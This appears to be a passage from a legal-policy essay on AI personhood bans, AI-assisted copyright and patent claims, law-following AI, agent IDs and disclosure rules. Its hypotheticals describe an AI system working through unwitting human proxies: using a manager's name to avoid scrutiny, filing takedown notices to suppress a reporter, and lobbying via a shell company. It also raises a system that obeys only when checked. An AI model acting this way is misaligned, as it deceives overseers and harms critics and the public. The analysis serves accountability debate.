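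The hardest of those questions is fair use, which lets people copy without permission for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. In *Lenz v. Universal Music*, a mother posted a 29-second video of her toddler dancing to a Prince song, and the music company had it removed. The Ninth Circuit held in 2015 that owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that they only need an honest belief that the use is not fair, even if that belief is unreasonable. The judges first suggested that a computer program might acceptably consider fair use, then deleted the passage in 2016, so it is still unclear whether a human has to do it.

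An AI system with access to a company's account could use copyright takedown notices to suppress criticism. Suppose a reporter quotes the cold-storage company's manual in an article about its generators, a week before the air agency votes. A notice in the company's name might get the article removed. The reporter could object, but the website would normally wait at least 10 business days before restoring the article, which would be after the vote. The company would be liable for a knowing misrepresentation, but that is hard to prove if the manager never read the notice.

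### Whether human-only rules encourage false names

Thaler's side argues that the present rules punish honesty. He disclosed what his system had done and got nothing, and Abbott says the Copyright Office has since refused many applicants who disclosed AI use, or made them give up the AI-generated parts. The New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works* warns that some creators may hide their use of AI to improve their chances of getting protection, because nobody knows how much human involvement is enough. Hidden use would be hard to detect. The Antonin Scalia Law School, which defends the human-author rule, accepts that AI output is not discernibly different from human work.

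The main reply is that most people who use AI don't need to lie. The D.C. Circuit stressed that a person who creates, operates or uses an AI system can be the author of a work made with it. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* welcomes the ruling but predicts that, for this reason, the human-author requirement will have little practical effect. The German judges likewise thought it reasonable to make applicants name a human, because they believed some human would have contributed enough to be named. The D.C. Circuit also rejected the argument that the rule would reduce creative work, because machines don't respond to financial incentives and people can still claim what they make with AI's help.

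This reply works for a chemist who directs a search, but not for the manager who signed for the refrigerant. A company with a valuable molecule and no human inventor has to give up the patent, keep the molecule secret or name someone falsely. The temptation to name someone falsely must be strong when a drug or refrigerant could be worth millions and the patent office presumes that the name is correct. Nobody knows how many applicants do it, because an undetected false name looks the same as a true one.

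Sng (2025), in *Stay Original*, suggests a narrower reform for copyright, in which the Copyright Office would change its disclosure requirement to focus on whether a work is original instead of who its author is. Sng leaves open whether a non-human can be an author. The change would not help with patents, but it might help people who use AI heavily, have contributed something of their own, and now worry that they will lose the whole registration if they disclose their AI use.

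Letting applicants name an AI system as the inventor, as Thaler wanted, would remove the company's reason to lie, as long as the company could still own the patent. But a system pursuing its own aim through an unwitting manager would still have reason to use the manager's name, because its own name on the form might lead someone to ask what it was doing.

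## Laws that deny AI personhood and make people answerable

Thaler's cases decided only who can be an inventor or an author. Four states have passed general laws declaring that AI is not a legal person: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. No AI system was a legal person in these states beforehand, so the laws did not change any system's status. They make it harder for judges and officials to recognize AI as a legal person later. Anyone may still sign what an AI system has written.

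Other laws and proposals specify who is answerable for what an AI system does, without addressing its legal status. These matter more for human proxies, though each has gaps.

### Four ways of denying personhood

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) forbids granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". It is among the rules on who can be a party to a civil lawsuit. Its second sentence preserves the status of any company, municipality or other entity that Idaho law recognised before July 1, 2022. The date probably refers to kinds of entity, so a newly formed LLC still counts as a person.

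The law therefore doesn't rule out companies run by software. According to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), Linda Halsey has argued that Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because it conflicts with the personhood of "autonomous corporations" operated through AI. The two rules can coexist because the legal person is the company, not the software. Oddly, this means that software that can't own a warehouse in Idaho can still run a company that owns one.

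The bill first introduced in the North Dakota Legislative Assembly would have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies as well as AI, with a further clause to protect existing ones. Legislators replaced that version with a definition. Under *House Bill No. 1361*, "person" in the state code does not include AI, animals, environmental elements or inanimate objects. Liebman notes that this governs how courts read the word and doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood. The same chapter, reproduced in *Other general definitions*, counts LLCs, trusts and "any legal or commercial entity" as organisations, and organisations as persons.

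Utah's law is the most thorough. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) bars governmental entities from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI and ten other categories, including plants, weather and astronomical objects. Under the code's definitions, the ban binds courts, the legislature, local lawmaking bodies and any other state or local body that decides cases or makes rules. Because the ban covers recognition, a Utah court apparently could not treat an AI system as a person even if another state had made it one.

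Tennessee's Senate Bill 837 originally defined "life" and limited "natural person" to living members of *Homo sapiens*, but an amendment removed both provisions. According to LegiList's *SB 837*, the text that passed provides only that "person" in the Tennessee Code does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. FastDemocracy reports that the Senate approved it 26–6, the House approved it 93–2, and it became Public Chapter 781 on April 28, 2026, though the law firm Orrick dates the law April 23. AI Law Wiki's *News-Tennessee-AI-Bills-Signed-April-2026* (2026) reports that Governor Bill Lee signed it.

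### What happens when a human signs

If a user sued as the next friend of a chatbot to stop its developer from retiring it, a state judge in Idaho or Utah would have to refuse to treat the chatbot as a plaintiff. In North Dakota and Tennessee, the chatbot could not use any statute that gives rights to a "person", though a judge might have a little more freedom in areas of judge-made law. Federal judges would usually reach the same result, because under Rule 17 the capacity to sue of a plaintiff that is neither an individual nor a corporation generally depends on the law of the state where the court sits. The state laws therefore block a kind of suit that courts had already made very hard to bring.

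If the user instead sues over the subscription, the laws have no effect, because the user is a person. Nor do they affect the cold-storage manager who approves forty letters without reading them, or Cold Chain Alliance, the shell company that hires a lobbyist on its software's advice.

The examples that legislators cite have the same problem. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors pointed to AI-powered robots as corporate chief executives and to chatbots on ballots, including in Wyoming. But the candidate in Cheyenne was Victor Miller, not a chatbot, and the county had said so before the vote. Under Tennessee's new definition, a human who promised to obey a chatbot in office could still run.

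Oklahoma's House Bill 3546, one of two more bills that have stalled, would have prohibited AI personhood. It passed the House 94–2 in March 2026 but never passed the Senate. LegiList's *HB 3546* lists its last recorded action on April 21, when it was on "General Order", the calendar for floor votes. The bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, told Oklahoma Watch that he may bring some of the ideas back, in an article that HPPR carried as *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026).

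Ohio's House Bill 469 may fail, but it would cover some arrangements that involve proxies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager, or to a "similar role". It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including digital assets. Whatever a system earned or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. A cryptocurrency wallet that nobody claims would then at least have an owner, but the developer, deployer and operator are often three different people, and the bill doesn't specify whose claim comes first.

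Bayern's memberless company would probably conflict with this bill, because an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever software decides looks much like giving the software a "similar role" to a manager's. The founder could still register in another state or, as the bill permits, appoint a human manager who approves everything.

Such a manager might breach the bill's duty of supervision, which would require owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" over any system whose outputs could reasonably affect people's welfare, property or safety. Inadequate supervision could count as negligence, but a negligence claim needs a victim, and an unread letter asking for a two-year delay doesn't physically injure anyone.

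The bill's definition of "owner" is also circular, because it includes any corporation that controls or operates an AI system. If an LLC holds the servers and follows the instructions of the software on them, the responsible owner is the company that the software runs. Ohio's drafters partly foresaw this, and their definition also covers whoever created the system, so a founder might remain responsible after leaving. A claimant could also reach the people behind a shell company by showing that they had deliberately underfunded it or used it to deflect liability.

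The bill had three committee hearings in October and November 2025, and TechNet, a technology industry group, testified against it, according to the Ohio Senate's *House Bill 469 Committee Activity*. The bill's sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee. In November 2026, he said none of the committee's AI bills was ready for a vote, and lawmakers had until mid-December to pass any, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*.

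| Law or bill | Status | What it stops | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | In force since 2022 | Any grant of personhood to AI | Companies that follow software's decisions |
| North Dakota | In force since 2023 | Reading "person" in the state code to include AI | Companies and trusts; a later statute that gives AI rights |
| Utah | In force since 2024 | Courts, legislators and rule-making bodies granting or recognising AI personhood | Private agreements to do what software recommends |
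| Tennessee | Enacted in April 2026 | Reading "person" in the state code to include software or machines | Anyone who signs for software |
| Oklahoma HB 3546 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | AI personhood | Companies and human signers |
| Ohio HB 469 | In committee in November 2026 | AI as an owner, officer, director or manager | A human manager who approves everything |

### Why legislators want these laws

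The most relevant reason here is accountability. Claggett wants to end "it wasn't me, the AI did it" as a legal defence, according to Ohio Capital Journal's *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (2025). Maynard worries that a company could blame a self-driving car for a crash. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), he compares AI to a hammer, a man-made tool with no claim to rights.

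That aim is sensible, but denying personhood does little to achieve it. A company already can't make an injured pedestrian sue the car instead. It can still argue that nobody at the company was careless, and a law saying the car is not a person doesn't affect that argument. The laws do prevent a developer from someday turning a system into a legal person with almost no money and leaving victims to sue it.

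Other supporters want to defend the status of humans. Jacob Thomsen of the North Dakota Family Alliance told senators that the rights in the state constitution "belong to a living biological person" (Thomsen, 2023, *Testimony Supporting House Bill 1361*). Tammy Nichols, the Idaho sponsor, told the law professor Sital Kalantry that natural rights come from human dignity and the Creator, "not algorithms".

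AI was often a secondary concern. The Associated Press article *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reports that Nichols wanted to block efforts to protect nature by giving it legal rights, and Liebman recounts that she warned colleagues about a tree that owns itself. A similar bill in Washington state followed the city of Everett's vote to give a river rights. That bill and others in South Carolina and Missouri copied Utah's list of eleven categories, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem.

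### What the critics say

Rost objects mainly that the laws have no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing new science. He accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but he cites a survey of 582 AI researchers whose median estimate was a 25% to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. He suggests legislators renew such laws every ten years, or review them if a body such as the National Academies reports that the science has changed.

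Legislatures can repeal these laws at any time, so Rost overstates their effect when he writes that they close the question permanently. An expiry date would mainly shift the burden of persuading a legislature to act from supporters of AI personhood to opponents. Rost also fears that researchers and regulators will treat the question as settled, as happened with gun research, whose funding fell 96% after Congress restricted its use in 1996. The comparison is loose because none of these laws deals with research funding.

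Kalantry (2025), in *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, objects that Idaho and Utah treat embryos as persons because they are genetically human and deny personhood to AI because it isn't, yet both states recognise corporations as persons. Alexander and colleagues draw a distinction that resolves part of this inconsistency. The law recognises the rights of humans because of what they are, whereas it creates corporate persons because they are useful. Genetics might explain who belongs in the first group, but it can't explain why AI could never join the second, which has always been open to things without genes.

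Kalantry nonetheless agrees with the legislators' conclusion. She prefers the legal scholar Jessica Berg's theory that a nonhuman deserves personhood if it has interests of its own that matter morally, or if its personhood would benefit people. Kalantry finds that current AI has no such interests and that its personhood would not benefit people. Developers could use the system to shield themselves from liability, as shareholders use a company, and courts seldom let claimants reach past a company to the people who control it. This is a better argument against AI personhood than any the sponsors gave, and it allows the conclusion to change if AI later meets either condition.

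In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, which represented Happy the elephant, asked a state court to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending when Rost wrote in 2026. Rost describes it as a separation-of-powers dispute over whether legislators may tell judges which persons to recognise.

### The case for giving AI rights

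Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose the reverse of these laws. They would give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims (civil claims for wrongs such as theft or damage), for the sake of human safety rather than the systems' welfare. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning human-level systems that carry out long-term plans, which they assume will by default pursue goals that humans don't want.

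They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. In an example with made-up numbers, humans and AI each score 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, the attacker scores 4 and the victim 0. Attacking scores higher whether the other side stays peaceful (4 to 3) or attacks (1 to 0), so both attack and score 1 instead of 3.

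Enforceable contracts that let the two sides trade work and goods for years might raise the value of lasting peace to 6 for each, more than the 4 either would get by attacking a peaceful partner. An AI system would also need property rights to keep what it earns and tort rights to protect it. By contrast, Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be needlessly harmed, like the one some animals have, would have little effect on the conflict.

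But in the example with trade, attacking is still the better response to an attack (a payoff of 1 rather than 0). Rights make peace possible but do not guarantee it, because each side has to expect the other to keep it. The gains also depend on the AI system continuing to want something that people can supply.

The proposal would bring into the open some of the lobbying and litigation that now happens through proxies. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Salib and Goldstein write that the law will need to govern AGI directly "rather than via human intermediaries". A system with its own legal capacity could sign its own contracts and answer for them in court. But corporations have had these rights for centuries, and people who run them still use nominees and shell companies when they want secrecy. A system with property could also hire more lobbyists. Contract, property and tort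 are mostly state law in the United States, so the bans in Idaho and Utah are direct obstacles to the proposal.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, signed in October 2025, added *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under that section, a civil defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

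The California section probably closes the "frolic" loophole in Gervais and Nay's theory. A company that used an AI system can no longer escape liability in the state by saying that the system pursued its own aim.

The law imposes no duty to supervise, register or label anything, and Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes it as narrow. The plaintiff still has to prove a claim. Under California Civil Code *CIV § 1714.46*, the defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A company could therefore drop the word "autonomously" and argue that nobody could have predicted what the system would do. Judges will have to decide how far that argument differs from the one the legislature barred.

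Enforcement depends on private lawsuits, so it works better against some uses of a proxy than others. A reporter whose article disappears after a false takedown notice has suffered a loss and may know whom to sue, but nobody has a claim for damages over a letter that asks for weaker generator limits. A manager who signed papers without knowing that AI wrote them could also argue that they never "used" AI.

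### Tying an agent to a responsible person

Section 1714.46 helps only a plaintiff who can find the defendant. As a remedy, technical researchers propose identifiers for AI agents, like vehicle registration numbers. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest attaching one to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, along with information that others can look up. An investigator could then learn whom to contact about an incident or how to get the system shut down.

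The duty would fall mainly on companies that deploy agents, and websites would do much of the enforcement by refusing agents without an ID. That could work where software connects directly to other software. For example, Regulations.gov could require IDs from anyone who submits comments in bulk, and RentAHuman could require them from agents that post jobs. RentAHuman's workers would then at least learn which account holder they were working for.

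An ID system fails as soon as a person passes on an AI's text. The cold-storage manager's letter is on company letterhead, with a human signature and no ID. An agent can also operate a web browser as a person would, and someone who runs an open-weight model at home may never apply for an ID. Even a valid ID could lead only to a nominee. Mark Hall, for example, did own Nimitz, but he didn't know what its patent covered.

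### Systems that refuse to break the law

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI agents a duty to obey the law. Human agents have this duty even when their employers tell them to break the law, and agency law developed on that assumption. An AI agent has no such duty, so a person could use one to do things an employee would refuse to do. The paper proposes that developers build agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the system would have legal duties without becoming a legal person.

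Somebody would have to choose which laws the system follows. Kolt and colleagues set out the choices involved, including which country's law applies, which areas of law count, how the system should interpret them and how certain its compliance must be. California's and New York's laws on frontier models already measure AI conduct by a human standard, referring to conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

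The laws an AI system follows greatly affect what it could do through human proxies. A system that followed only criminal law would refuse to forge a resident's name or arrange a political donation in someone else's name, and it shouldn't draft a declaration that falsely names a manager as the inventor of a refrigerant. It could still write to a regulator for its own purposes, because lobbying is legal. If it also had to follow agency law, it would owe loyalty to the company that uses it. An employee who slipped a private letter in among a manager's papers would breach that duty, so the system would have to refuse to do the same. But the duty of loyalty would not stop it from sending forty letters that a careless manager had told it to handle.

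Developers would have to train and test AI systems for compliance with the law, and regulators would have to check it. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes verifying that agents obey the law before they receive government power. That is a practical place to start, since a government can refuse to buy a system that fails. Outside government, a user could retrain an open-weight model to remove the restriction, or give a compliant model false facts. A system might also obey mainly when it expects to be checked.

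### What the First Amendment lets governments require

Several of these remedies would work better if people had to disclose when a message came from an AI system. In the United States, the Constitution limits such rules because the person who signs the message has rights, even though the AI system has none.

In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a school tax in Westerville, Ohio, some of them signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because its law required a name and address on campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2, holding that the First Amendment protects the choice to remain anonymous. The majority said lobbyists were different because their direct access to legislators can look corrupt if it is secret.

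The second case, *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), concerned disclosure to the government alone. California required charities to give its attorney general the names of their largest donors confidentially. The Court struck down the requirement 6–3. The state collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but rarely used them to start an investigation, and it had accidentally put many of the confidential forms online. Under the ruling, a government that demands such information must tailor the demand narrowly to a real need.

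In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of nine justices upheld disclosure rules for election spending. The rules required groups that broadcast advertisements about candidates shortly before an election to identify themselves in the advertisement, and to file a report if they spent more than $10,000 in a year. The Court reasoned that disclosure doesn't prevent anyone from speaking and helps voters judge the message.

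A law that required every constituent to label a letter that AI had helped to write would therefore be legally vulnerable. It would cover someone who asked a chatbot to fix the grammar, much as Ohio's law covered a woman handing out leaflets. A confidential register of everyone who runs an AI agent would resemble California's donor lists. The register would be more likely to survive a challenge if it covered only agents that file in bulk or handle money, and if officials actually used it. Beneficial-ownership reporting and amicus disclosure have met similar objections.

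Rules on paid campaigns look safer. A state could probably make an organisation that spends heavily on lobbying report its payments for AI-written messages as well as its payments to human lobbyists. States also have more freedom to regulate commercial speech, where the Court more readily accepts required disclosures of purely factual, uncontroversial information. Many states want companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and Connecticut, Washington and Utah require AI developers to embed data that lets users check whether AI made a photo or video, HPPR reports. Those duties fall on companies, not individual speakers, but embedded data won't help identify an AI-written letter, because anyone can copy the words without the data.

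A labeling requirement can also fail in court because of its details. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law on deceptive AI-made election material after a satirist challenged it. The label the law required on his parody would have filled the whole screen.

The part of SB 1159 that forbids using AI to invent human participants is a ban on deception, which is easier to defend than a duty to disclose. It would probably not apply to Cold Chain Alliance, whose manager can claim the software's letter as the company's own speech. That claim would be weak if no human had chosen any of the letter's words. To find out, the government would have to question the manager about how the company reached its decision, and a court would want a good reason before allowing that.
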